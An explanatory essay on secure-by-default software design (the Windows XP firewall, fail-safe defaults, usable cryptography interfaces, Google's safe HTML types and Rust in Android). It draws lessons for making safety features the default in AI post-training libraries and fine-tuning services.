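# Secure-by-default design in software security as a model for AI alignment tools

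## What does "secure by default" mean, and what would it mean for alignment tools?

Secure by default is the principle that software should be safe as delivered, before the customer changes any settings. Windows XP, released in 2001, included a firewall to block unsolicited incoming network traffic, but in early versions it was off unless a setup wizard had turned it on. According to Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004), owners who wanted it had to open the properties of each network connection, find the Advanced tab and tick a box. Service Pack 2, an update released in August 2004, turned on a revised firewall by default for every connection.

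In August 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Blaster began to spread through a programming error that Microsoft had patched in mid-July. It could infect an unpatched computer without any action by the user. Security organisations advised customers to use a firewall to block the ports, or network entry points, that the worm used. Windows XP already included a firewall, but it was off by default. Within days, Microsoft decided to ship XP with the firewall on, as Bekker reported in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). Steven Lipner, the company's director of security strategy, still thought the old setting had probably been right when XP first shipped.

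The new setting interfered with some software. *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told owners to back up their data before updating because the changes might cause problems for some programs. In *Part 2* of Microsoft's description of the update, Andersen and Abella (2004) listed fifteen administrative tools that could no longer reach a remote computer because the firewall now blocked the port they used. A single typed command reopened the port, and beside it they warned that open ports can be a weakness. Such a command is an escape hatch, which is a deliberate, visible way to override the safe default when a task requires it. Microsoft accepted the breakage because, as it explained in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2*, security features were hard to find and people often ignored them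 for fear that "something might break".

### Two terms and a guide

The standard definitions come from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which CISA published in April 2023 with nine other American and foreign agencies. A product is secure by design when its maker treats customers' security as a goal from before development starts and builds the product accordingly. It is secure by default when it resists common attacks out of the box, with no further steps by the customer and at no extra cost. The agencies compare these protections to seat belts, which come with every new car.

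Blaster shows how the two come apart. The programming error in Windows was a failure of design, and no setting could have repaired it. The idle firewall was a failure of default. With the firewall on, the error would still have sat in the code, but the worm's traffic should not have reached it. The remedies differ too. Under design the agencies list such work as code review and a move to memory-safe languages, which rule out errors like writing past the end of a buffer. Under default they ask makers to abolish shared factory passwords, and to give administrators a second login check that they must opt out of instead of into. (A later edition, from CISA and 17 partners, kept only "secure by design" in its title, and many people now use that phrase for both ideas.)

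The agencies also propose judging a product's defaults, roughly, by the length of its hardening guide, which lists the steps a customer takes to make the product safe. Many organisations do not know that such guides exist, so their devices stay exposed, while attackers can use the guides to find weak points. The agencies want makers to build these steps into the product until the hardening guide is no longer needed, and to write a loosening guide instead. A loosening guide starts from the safe state and explains which changes a customer might make and the risk of each one. Andersen and Abella's command for reopening a port, with its warning, was a small loosening guide nineteen years earlier. The agencies think it is best to have no setting at all, only the safe behaviour.

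The agencies concede that software built to their standard will still have vulnerabilities, and the defaults they ask for cover only prevalent threats.

### Fail-safe defaults

A week after the guidance appeared, members of CISA's staff acknowledged that others had made the same complaint decades earlier. The classic statement is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a system denies access unless someone has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. It was already the first of the principles in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), which Saltzer drew from the experience of building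 Multics, a shared computer system in use at MIT.

The argument depends on what happens when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose a company keeps its payroll file on a shared machine. Under the permission rule, the file carries a list of the people who may read it. If a clerk leaves an accountant off the list, the accountant is refused access and complains the same morning, and the clerk adds the name. Nobody gets in because of the mistake. Under the exclusion rule, the file carries a list of the people who may not read it. If the clerk is just as careless and forgets to list a temporary worker, that worker can read every salary and has no reason to report it. Everybody else's work goes on as before, so the file could stay exposed for years.

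Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that some objects in a large system will never get proper thought. The default is the only decision anyone makes about those objects, so it should be to refuse access.

Saltzer and Schroeder use "default" in a slightly different sense from CISA's guidance. They mean what a mechanism does when no rule applies, while CISA means the settings a product ships with. The XP firewall involves both senses, because a firewall is a permission list (it drops all unrequested incoming traffic except what the owner has allowed), and the 2003 dispute was over whether it should be on from the day of purchase. Multics also had something like a shipped setting. Every directory held an initial access list, which the system copied onto each new file, so users had to act only if they wanted different permissions.

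A refusal doesn't harm the payroll file, but it does inconvenience the accountant, as it did the administrators who lost their remote tools in 2004. Saltzer admitted that Multics broke the rule against exclusion in one place. An owner could open a file to a whole project and then shut out a single member by name, because listing every other member was too clumsy. He and Schroeder later wrote that their principles serve best as warnings, and that a violation is a reason to review the design again.

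### What an alignment tool is

Alignment is the work of making an AI model behave as its developers intend, including when a user asks for something harmful. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a threat as easily as a recipe, and it is a poor assistant. Developers then use post-training to make it a good assistant. They train it on example conversations, then on judgements about which of two answers is better, or on a reward that a program computes, such as whether the model's code passes its tests. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests largely at this stage.

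Most people who adapt a model take a finished one and train it further on their own data or their own reward, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters so that new letters follow the house style. The two main ways to do this are with a post-training library or a fine-tuning service. A post-training library, such as Hugging Face's TRL, supplies ready-made training routines. The developer names a model, a dataset and a method in a short script, and the library fills in the many settings that the script leaves out. A fine-tuning service does the training on the provider's machines. The developer uploads a file of examples and gets access to a private version of the model.

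The hospital may put a guardrail around the finished model, which is a filter or check that inspects what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what it does when it can act on other systems. Like most safety methods, guardrails carry an alignment tax, meaning they take time or money or reduce performance. A guardrail that runs a second model over every message adds delay and expense, and it sometimes blocks an innocent question about medicines. Making a method the default extends its tax from the developers who chose it to everyone who has not opted out, so the tax has to be low before anyone can reasonably leave the method on for all.

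A safe default for an alignment tool is a setting that gives developers the safer model if they change nothing. Documentation that advises developers to add a guardrail and run their own tests is what CISA would call a hardening guide.

### Switch on, tune, remember

In the summer of 2003, a careful Windows XP owner had to turn on the firewall, choose which traffic to allow, and remember to install the July patch. Developers who use alignment tools likewise have to turn a feature on, tune it, and remember a step.

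A developer might build a homework helper on a freely downloadable model whose maker offers a guardrail as a separate download. If the developer never connects the guardrail, the helper answers pupils just as fluently and no error appears. Saltzer and Schroeder feared this kind of failure, in which a mistake allows something instead of blocking it. Software built on their principle would not start until the developer either connected the guardrail or wrote a line of code declining it, and a colleague reviewing the code could see that line and ask about it.

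Tuning a protection takes more knowledge than switching one on. A model in training can drift into odd behaviour that happens to earn a high reward, so post-training libraries offer a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point (the KL penalty). Somebody has to choose a weight for this penalty that is high enough to have an effect but low enough for the model to learn. An on-off protection has an obviously safer setting, but there may be no single weight that suits both a homework helper and a program that writes code, so whoever sets the default has to guess how the library will be used.

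Developers have to remember some safety steps because no default setting can perform them. For example, fine-tuning can weaken refusals that the original model had learned, so a developer who gets a model back from a fine-tuning service should repeat the safety tests that the original passed. But the new model does the task it was tuned for, and nothing about it prompts the developer to test. The service would have to run the tests itself as part of every job, and flag or withhold any model that failed.

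Making a feature the default fully solves the problem only when all the user had to do was switch it on. If the feature needs tuning, a default helps to the extent that one value works for many tasks. If it depends on a step that users forget, the maker has to automate that step.

### Why people keep the default

This matters only if developers leave settings alone. Psychologists have studied this tendency mostly in consumers, patients and donors. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, comparing people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices the average increase was 27 percentage points, so if 40 in 100 people would tick an empty box, about 67 would leave a ticked one as it is. Results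 varied very widely, though. Ten datasets showed no significant effect, and in two, preselecting an option significantly reduced its uptake.

Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three explanations for why people keep defaults: keeping the default takes less effort, people read it as advice from whoever set it, and they come to see it as the status quo, something they would lose by switching. Coders rated how strongly each study's design involved each explanation. Default effects were larger in studies rated higher for implied advice or a sense of the status quo. Ratings for effort showed no such link, but hardly any of the studies had varied how hard it was to switch, so this is weak evidence about effort either way. In software, people also keep defaults through inattention, as with the organisations that had never heard of their hardening guides. For alignment tools, implied advice may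 be the more troublesome reason, because a developer who finds a protection switched off in a respected library can easily conclude that experts consider it unnecessary.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the estimated size of the effect. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates averages of published studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no such bias in favour of defaults. Adjusting for publication bias raised their estimate to 0.80, though they advised caution about the check. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a different and broader collection of studies, covering all kinds of "nudges", or changes in how a choice is presented. After correction, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, the group that would most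 naturally include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, and the evidence for any average effect was inconclusive.

Others think both averages are misleading. The research blog Data Colada argued that the studies in the collection are too different for any average of them, corrected or not, to be meaningful. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), even the corrected models estimate a large spread around the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, so many individual nudges could work well even though the average is close to zero. Nobody in this exchange corrected the figures for defaults separately. It seems fair to conclude that defaults often change choices, sometimes a great deal, but that the 27-point figure doesn't predict the effect of a new setting in new software.

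There is even less evidence about people who train models. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) is a pilot study that logged data scientists' work with scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Experts mostly chose their own parameters when setting up a model, while students tended to keep the library's defaults. Since the researchers did not vary the defaults, the study cannot show what effect different ones would have had. Still, one would expect this pattern if safe defaults protect beginners most and experts override them, in which case experts need to know what they are giving up.

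Microsoft could choose one firewall setting for nearly all home computers because hardly any of them needed to accept connections from strangers. Few post-training settings are that easy to choose. The safe value may depend on the task, and perhaps nobody knows it yet for some protections. Which lessons of software security carry over to post-training tools, and which depended on the firewall being a simple case?

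## How can an interface make the safe choice the easy one?

Windows XP owners had only one setting to leave unchanged, but a programmer who uses a library makes choices in nearly every line, because each function takes inputs and some combinations are unsafe. The library's functions, with their names, inputs and default values, make up its interface, or API (application programming interface). The interface's designer decides how much a programmer must know to get a safe result, and what happens if they don't know it.

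### The pit of success

The best-known name for this kind of design, the "pit of success", comes from a talk about software speed. Rico Mariani, a performance architect at Microsoft, gave it to senior engineers in October 2003. He spoke about .NET, the company's platform for building applications, and Brad Abrams, who attended, wrote up the talk in Microsoft's *The Pit of Success*. Engineers had trimmed bytes inside the platform and measured solid gains in laboratory tests, but the company's own applications hardly benefited because other problems slowed them down far more. A few days' work on one application gained more than all the platform changes together. Abrams insisted that the developers of these applications were not "a bunch of clowns". In some places the platform's design had led them the wrong way. Mariani wanted customers to "simply fall into winning practices", and he counted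 it as the platform's failure whenever it made trouble easy to get into.

Abrams thought this was the key to designing any interface. In his example, when a library has two similar types, the one most people should use gets the plain name `Foo` and the other is called `FooBase`. Jeff Atwood took up the phrase in Coding Horror's *Falling Into The Pit of Success* and added the useful condition that a good system makes the wrong things "annoying (but not impossible)".

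One reader told Abrams that every designer already wants the obvious way to be the right way, but that designers tend to build what is obvious to themselves. The reader asked for usability research on programmers. Abrams answered that Microsoft employed several people full time to do this research, but he gave no results, so the exchange provides no evidence.

### One function, five designs

Take an app that keeps a diary on a phone and encrypts each entry with AES, a standard cipher. AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. Most entries are longer than that, so the program also needs a rule for handling a series of blocks, called a mode. The simplest mode, ECB, treats every block separately:

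C_i = E_K(M_i)

Here M_i is the i-th block of the entry, E_K is the cipher with key K, and C_i is the scrambled block. Equal blocks produce equal scrambled blocks, so a thief can see where the diary repeats itself. Cryptographers judge a mode by a game in which an attacker submits two messages of the same length, receives the encryption of one, and guesses which it was. Against ECB, the attacker submits one message of two identical blocks and another of two different blocks. The two scrambled blocks match only if the first message was encrypted, so the attacker always guesses correctly.

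A better mode, CBC, mixes each block with the scrambled block before it:

C_i = E_K(M_i ⊕ C_{i−1})

Here ⊕ is the bitwise XOR of two blocks, and C_0 is a starting block that should be random and new for each message. If it is, the same entry looks different every time the app encrypts it, and the attacker in the game can do no better than guess.

A Java programmer could request encryption with `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, which names a good cipher but does not specify the mode. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* that both Java and Android defaulted to ECB. The documentation for that call did not mention this default.

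The mildest repair is to change the default so that the programmer's existing line produces CBC with a random starting block. Programmers don't have to learn anything new, but they can still override the default by accident, for instance by pasting in code that names ECB. Changing the default later also means that an updated app can't read diary entries written by the old version. Egele and colleagues thought the change was worth making anyway. The developers of PyTorch, a library for building AI models, faced the same difficulty when they changed an unsafe default.

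Some inputs, such as an encryption key, have no safe default. If the library supplied the key, every app would share it and it would not be secret. The function should therefore require the key as an argument and refuse to run without it, so that a programmer who forgets finds out at once. But the function can't tell a good key from a bad one. The programmer can type `"diary2012"` into the source code, and anybody who takes the app apart can read it there. Egele and colleagues found Google's AdMob, an advertising library, in 36% of the apps they collected. AdMob left the starting block to the default, which was random in this case and therefore safe, but it used a constant key, which undid the protection.

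The designer can remove the parameters altogether and offer one high-level function, `encrypt(entry, key)`, along with `new_key()` to make a random key. The programmer can no longer choose a bad mode because the function doesn't accept one. Hiding the choice also lets the library's maintainers revise it. In 2013, Egele and colleagues recommended CBC with a random starting block as a sane default. Crylogger, a later tool from Columbia University, counted CBC as a fault in some settings. SoS-VO's *Popular Android Apps Are Rife With Cryptographic Vulnerabilities* explains that attackers can exploit it when a client and a server exchange messages. The maintainers of `encrypt` could replace CBC once, provided that the function still recognised old entries, and spare a programmer from fixing forty separate lines that specified it.

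In many languages, an interface can use types to block an unsafe call before the program runs. A type is a label on a value, and the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks these labels. Suppose `encrypt` accepts only a key of type `SecretKey`, and only `new_key()` can produce one. Then `encrypt(entry, "diary2012")` does not compile, because a piece of text is not a `SecretKey`. The programmer sees the error within seconds, before the faulty app can reach any user. This protection depends on every function that produces a `SecretKey`. If the library also offers `key_from_password()`, a programmer can pass a constant to that function and get a valid but unsafe key.

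**An escape hatch with an alarming name.** Sooner or later someone has to read a file that an old device encrypted with ECB. The designer could put that function in a separate part of the library and call it `hazmat.decrypt_ecb_insecure()`. Programmers who need it can use it, but they have to type the warning themselves. A reviewer who wants to know whether a large program does anything risky can search for one word and read the few places where it turns up. (The name is borrowed from life: the Python library cryptography.io keeps its simple functions in a layer called "recipes" and its low-level ones in a layer called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials.)

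### What developers do with these interfaces

Egele and colleagues measured how often the unsafe default led to insecure apps. They collected 145,095 apps from Google's app store in 2012 and wrote a program that traced the values reaching each encryption call. The program successfully analysed 11,748 apps that used cryptography, and 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six basic rules. The most common fault was using ECB. 5,656 apps named a cipher and received ECB by default, while 2,000 requested ECB explicitly. A constant key was used in 3,644 apps.

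These figures suggest that a better default would have fixed nearly three-quarters of the ECB cases, but not the rest. They also suggest that documentation is not a reliable safeguard. Android's secure random number generator was the only function the researchers examined that came with a useful security discussion. That discussion warned about starting the generator from a fixed value, but 1,629 apps did so anyway.

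One open-source password manager in the collection shows how long a willing developer can take to encrypt data securely. Its first versions used ECB. Over two years, the author moved to CBC but wrote a fixed starting block into the code, then made the block random but used the ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

A rule violation isn't always exploitable, though. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* reports that all 1,780 apps in the Crylogger team's own test broke at least one of 26 rules. When the researchers reverse-engineered 28 apps by hand, they could confirm that 14 were open to attack.

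*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) used an experiment to test whether a different interface changes the result, which surveys of finished apps cannot show. The researchers emailed tens of thousands of Python programmers found through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and assigned volunteers to one of five encryption libraries, largely at random. PyCrypto and M2Crypto leave most choices to the programmer, while Keyczar, PyNaCl and cryptography.io were built to be easier to use safely. Participants wrote short pieces of code in a browser for either symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock data, or public-key encryption, which uses a pair of keys. The analysis covers 256 people who finished.

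The three simplified libraries prevented mistakes by removing the choices that led to them. In the task of encrypting a text with a single key, graders counted 17 weak ciphers, 23 weak modes and 29 fixed or empty initialization vectors among PyCrypto users, and none among users of the simplified libraries. Across the symmetric tasks, the odds that a working solution was also secure were about 11 times as high with PyNaCl as with PyCrypto, 19 times with cryptography.io and 25 times with Keyczar. The margins are wide (6 to 95 for Keyczar), but even the low ends are large. Years of Python experience made no noticeable difference to security.

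Few participants could make Keyczar work, so its security scores cover only those who persisted. Its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure, and were about half as likely as PyCrypto users to complete all the tasks. The documentation caused much of the trouble, and one participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." A developer who gives up on the safe library may well choose the popular unsafe one, which these participants preferred.

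Poor documentation also led programmers to copy insecure code from elsewhere. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, although PyCrypto's own pages recommended AES. Nine of them named blog posts or forum answers they had used, and the researchers found insecure code there. Many programmers in effect default to whatever the first search result contains, and a library's designer can compete with it only by supplying examples good enough to copy.

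Acar and colleagues also asked participants whether their code was secure. In 78 of 396 tasks, or about 20%, participants believed their insecure code was secure. No feature of the libraries or the participants reliably predicted this error. A developer who made it would have no reason to open the hardening guide.

Everyone in that experiment knew they were supposed to encrypt something. The instructions described an app for volunteers collecting evidence in dangerous places, whose devices might be seized. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, studied what happens when nobody mentions security. Posing as a start-up that had lost its developer, they hired freelancers to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. They told half the freelancers to store passwords securely and the other half only to make registration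 work. The right way to store a password is to run it through a slow one-way function called a hash, mixed with a random value called a salt, so that a thief who copies the database cannot read the passwords or look them up in a prepared table.

In the first submissions, 13 of the 21 prompted freelancers in the analysis used some form of hashing, compared with 4 of the 21 unprompted ones. That count includes five who used MD5, a fast and outdated hash, with no salt. Eight of the 43 people in the full sample relied at some stage on Base64, which only rewrites text in another alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. When the researchers sent back submissions that stored passwords as plain text and asked for secure storage, the freelancers took a median of about three hours to add it, and one asked for another €20.

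In this small study, results varied with the kind of function a freelancer chose. Seven used bcrypt, which generates its own salt, and all seven scored six points out of seven. Five used PBKDF2, which requires the programmer to supply a salt, and four of them supplied a random one. The other 17 who hashed used functions that neither generate nor require a salt. Only three of them added one, and only one of those salts was random. The freelancers chose the functions themselves, so knowledgeable developers may have preferred bcrypt. But the pattern is consistent with automatic protection working best, a required argument working nearly as well, and optional protection mostly going unused.

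Earlier experiments by the same group show the limit of this. The group gave 40 computer science students a similar task, half using Spring, a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords securely, and half using plain Java. Among students who achieved some security, all but one of the Spring users scored six out of seven, while scores in plain Java ranged from two to six. But none of the 20 students who hadn't been told to care about security stored passwords securely, whether they used Spring or plain Java. Spring's function helped only students who chose to call it. To protect the others, Spring would have had to hash the password inside the step that saves a new user, which everyone had to write anyway. A guardrail that a model's maker offers as a separate download also protects only those who choose to use it.

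The Python and freelancer experiments were both short. Acar and colleagues used small, unpaid tasks with no delivery date, and Naiakshina and colleagues set no time limit and had about ten people in each group. Nobody had to maintain the code for years or add a feature the night before a launch, when developers might be most tempted to drop an awkward safe function. Neither experiment changed a single default while holding everything else fixed. The Python libraries differed in documentation and features as well as in the number of choices, so the odds ratios compare whole libraries. Acar and colleagues called for longer studies of how such changes affect real code.

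### Safe types at Google

The longest record of such an interface in use comes from Google, where Christoph Kern and others set out to end script injection, also called cross-site scripting or XSS. Kern's *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014) explains the attack with an imaginary photo-sharing site. One user invites another to view an album, and the site builds a notification that includes the album's title. If the title contains code and the site inserts it into the page unchanged, the second user's browser runs the code with that user's privileges. A single case is easy to fix by escaping the title, which means replacing characters such as `<` with harmless equivalents so that the browser displays the title as text.

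A large application inserts text into its pages in hundreds or thousands of places, and ordinary text, web addresses and style settings each need different treatment. One mistake is enough to make the application vulnerable. Google had tried training, code review and automatic scanning, which reduced the number of bugs but gave little confidence that none remained.

Kern's team applied the fourth design, types, to the function that writes to the page, which had previously accepted any text. Programmers then used a template system that automatically escapes every value except those of type `SafeHtml`, a type for values that cannot run an attacker's code when a browser displays them. Text from a user doesn't have this type, so the system escapes it without the programmer needing to know where it came from.

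Some values should contain formatting, such as the "about me" box in Kern's example, where users may write in bold. In the old version of the site, the developer had switched off escaping for that box, assuming that the site's own editor produced only harmless formatting. But an attacker could bypass the editor and send anything. The new system has no such switch, so the developer must pass the text through a sanitizer, a function that removes whatever could run as code and returns `SafeHtml`. The sanitizer uses an "unchecked conversion", which labels any text as safe without inspecting it. Security experts must review each use of this escape hatch, and Google's build system restricts which code may call it.

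In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern report that the compiler gives an error wherever a programmer calls one of the browser's risky functions directly, and that code with errors cannot enter Google's shared repository. A team with an unusual need can ask for an exemption, which experts review and add to a central list. The researchers describe exemptions as very rare relative to the size of the code. In a response to NIST, the US standards agency, Google compared its exempt sections to the "unsafe" blocks of the programming language Rust.

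One of Google's largest applications had 31 XSS bugs recorded in 2012. It switched to the strict templates in early 2013, and in the year to mid-2014 four were recorded, none of them in the last six months. A second application, still partway through the change, went from 21 to nine. Kern calls these counts anecdotal, since code size, complexity and training also affect them. Ten years later, in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024), he reported that each large application used to produce tens of XSS bugs a year, whereas all the applications built on the new frameworks now produced a low single-digit number combined. A small team of security engineers maintains the system for many thousands of developers.

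Google's engineers counted their own company's bugs, without a comparison group, and other defences improved during the same decade. But better training, which Google had already tried, can't easily explain a fall from tens of bugs per application to a handful across all applications. This is also the only evidence here that covers years of ordinary work, including work under deadlines, although nobody has isolated the deadlines' effect.

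Two conditions made this possible. In a typical web application, escaping gives the correct result for the vast majority of values, so the strict rule seldom gets in anyone's way. Experts also know quite precisely which text a browser will run as code, so the label `SafeHtml` can have a definite meaning. A fine-tuning service could use the same structure. Training would return an `UntestedModel`, the function that puts a model online would accept only a `TestedModel`, and only the safety tests could turn one into the other. But the new label would mean that the model had passed certain tests, which is a much weaker guarantee than `SafeHtml` provides.

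### When the simple interface lacks something

Critics of simple interfaces object that people with unusual needs will improvise when the interface doesn't support them, and that their workarounds can be worse than anything the designer removed.

The Python experiment supports part of this. One task was to store a key in a password-protected file, which requires turning the password into a key. PyNaCl had no function for that, so the 29 PyNaCl participants in the symmetric group wrote their own, and the graders counted 17 insecure home-made schemes. The simple layer of cryptography.io also lacked the function, but its lower-level hazmat layer had one, with good documentation close to the encryption example. The graders counted three home-made schemes among the 39 cryptography.io participants. Ten of those participants used a fixed salt, however, so people could still misuse the hazmat layer.

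Restoring all the parameters could also lead to unsafe choices. PyCrypto gave its users the most freedom, and on the same task its 41 participants produced 11 home-made schemes and 15 cases without a proper step for deriving a key from a password. A simple layer seems to help if it covers the common tasks, including supporting ones such as storing a key, and if the same library includes a documented way to go beyond it. Acar and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and add that designers should make even the low-level functions easy to combine safely.

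An exit from the safe interface loses its value when ordinary work depends on it. Most of the public-key tasks in cryptography.io required the hazmat layer, and it was the only library whose users did worse on security with public-key tasks than with symmetric ones. Programmers soon stop heeding a warning that they all have to type. Google can avoid this because it employs both the programmers and the reviewers, and it can extend the safe functions when requests for exemptions accumulate. The maintainers of a public library usually can't see who uses the exit or require a review.

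Most post-training libraries are in the second position, and some of their users have legitimate reasons to override the safe default. For example, a researcher who tests defences may need to train a model to misbehave. If the library offered no way to do so, the researcher could copy its code and delete the check, and colleagues might then share the copy with no sign that the check was missing. A named setting in the original library would at least be visible to anyone who later read the script.

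## What do memory-safe languages show about removing a whole class of error?

`SafeHtml` protects programs at Google because the company can require its programmers to use it. A programming language can build in protection for everyone who writes in it, and memory-safe languages do this for an old and dangerous group of errors. Google has published several years of figures on what happened when developers of Android, its phone operating system, began writing new code in a memory-safe language.

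### Two memory errors, and how Rust stops them

A program keeps its data in a long row of numbered bytes. To store something, such as a photo caption, it reserves a stretch of the row, called a buffer. Suppose it reserves 16 bytes and a user sends a 40-byte caption. Unless the programmer included a check that the caption fits, a program written in C writes the first 16 bytes into the buffer and the other 24 over whatever comes next. That could be another user's caption, or the address of the code to run next. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses the 24 bytes carefully may be able to take over the program.

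These errors are still common. Google's December 2026 Android fixes covered 85 flaws. According to RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026), one was an error in the MPEG-2 video decoder that could make it write outside its memory and let an attacker run code without any action by the phone's owner. Google had no reports that anyone had exploited it.

A use-after-free is a memory error in which one part of a program releases a buffer and another part later uses the buffer's old address. By then, the space may hold something else, such as a password. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* reports that memory errors account for an overwhelming majority of the previously unknown flaws that Google's researchers have tracked in real attacks.

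Rust, a language designed for the same low-level work that C and C++ usually do, handles the two errors differently. Rust keeps track of the length of every ordinary buffer, and the compiler adds a bounds check to each access by index unless it can prove the check unnecessary. If a program tries to write byte 17 of a 16-byte buffer, it stops with an error, so the mistake is still in the code but causes a crash instead of letting an attacker take over the program.

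Rust's compiler catches a use-after-free before the program runs. Each value has one owner, and the program releases the value when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the value, but the compiler rejects any borrow that might outlast it, and nobody may change a value while someone else is still reading it. Take a program that holds a list of names:

```
let first = &names[0];
names.push("Zoe");
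println!("{first}");
```

The first line borrows the first name and the second adds a new one. If the list is full, adding a name means moving the whole list to a larger buffer and releasing the old one, so the third line would read released memory. The Rust compiler rejects this code. The equivalent C++ compiles, and it may pass every test until a name is added when the list is full.

Some necessary code can't satisfy these rules. A driver has to write to a fixed hardware address, and a call to an old C library runs code that Rust's compiler can't check. Rust allows such operations inside a block marked `unsafe`. Most of the other checks still apply there, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, calls it a common misconception that `unsafe` turns them off.

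### Android's record

The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new work around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. The share had fallen to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Across the industry, the share is usually about 70%.

A share can fall just because other problems multiply, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google had projected 36 for 2024. Combined with the shares, the 2019 count and Google's projection imply that all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 a year to about 114. Rust reduced the memory-safety errors it was built to prevent but did little about other kinds. Kobzol (2026) points out in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that a programmer can forget to restrict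 an administrators' page in any language.

The 2025 share is a year old, and the search for flaws has sped up since. Google fixed 216 Android vulnerabilities in November 2026 alone (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). That total doesn't separate memory errors from other kinds, so it isn't evidence for or against the trend.

### Why it was enough to start with new code

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, which makes the fall surprising. Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024), in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, explain it by the age of the code. Programmers introduce flaws when they write or change code, and over time people find and fix them. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the share of an original batch that remains after t years is

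e^(−t/λ)

With λ at 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, about 14% of the flaws remain after five years, so five-year-old code has a flaw density about 7.4 times lower than new code. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos and colleagues found longer lifetimes in open-source software, which lower the factor to 3.4.

Suppose a team adds 100 memory flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average. The code then holds about 250 at any time. If the team switches to a memory-safe language for new code and adds only 20 flaws a year, the total drops to about 77 after five years and settles at 50, without anyone rewriting old code. If the team had instead rewritten its oldest code, it would have replaced the part with the fewest flaws per line and kept adding 100 flaws a year.

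Google's simulation assumes a more gradual change, in which the code base doubles every six years and developers take ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. The amount of unsafe code grows throughout, but the number of memory flaws still falls sharply by the end.

The weak point in this argument is that researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that somebody found. A flaw that has sat unnoticed in an old driver for twenty years isn't in the data. In 2026, AI models started to find such flaws in large numbers. Releases of the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, had fixed an average of around 500 catalogued vulnerabilities each. According to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), the number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2, and many of the flaws were in old or obscure drivers.

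These counts cover more than memory errors, and SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that almost any kernel bug fix touching on security can earn a catalogue entry and that most of the new finds are minor. Still, old code evidently held more flaws than people had noticed. The same tools also help fix flaws sooner. OpenAI reported that its model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the kernel, as Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. There is still a case for writing new code in a safe language, because new unsafe code would give the models more flaws to find. But it is now harder to argue that a team can leave its old code alone.

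Rewriting old code is also getting easier. In *Scaling Memory Safety*, Google's security engineers describe using AI to translate giflib, an old C library for GIF images, into Rust. They tested the result with differential fuzzing, which feeds both versions the same generated inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. The Rust version kept the original's speed. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that the AI's translations still needed human oversight.

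Teams can also start by replacing the old code most exposed to attack. The Pixel 10 is the first Pixel phone with memory-safe code in its modem. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* (2026) describes how engineers used Rust to replace the component that reads replies from the internet's address system, which may contain data written by an attacker. The replacement added 371 kilobytes, which the engineers thought might be too much for smaller devices. It also slowed the modem at first, because the build process had swapped the modem's tuned memory-copying routines for Rust's generic ones, but a one-line script fixed this. The rest of the modem's software, tens of megabytes, is still mostly memory-unsafe.

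### How far to trust the thousandfold figure

Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust. The Android team has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which it fixed before release. Vander Stoep calculates a density of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

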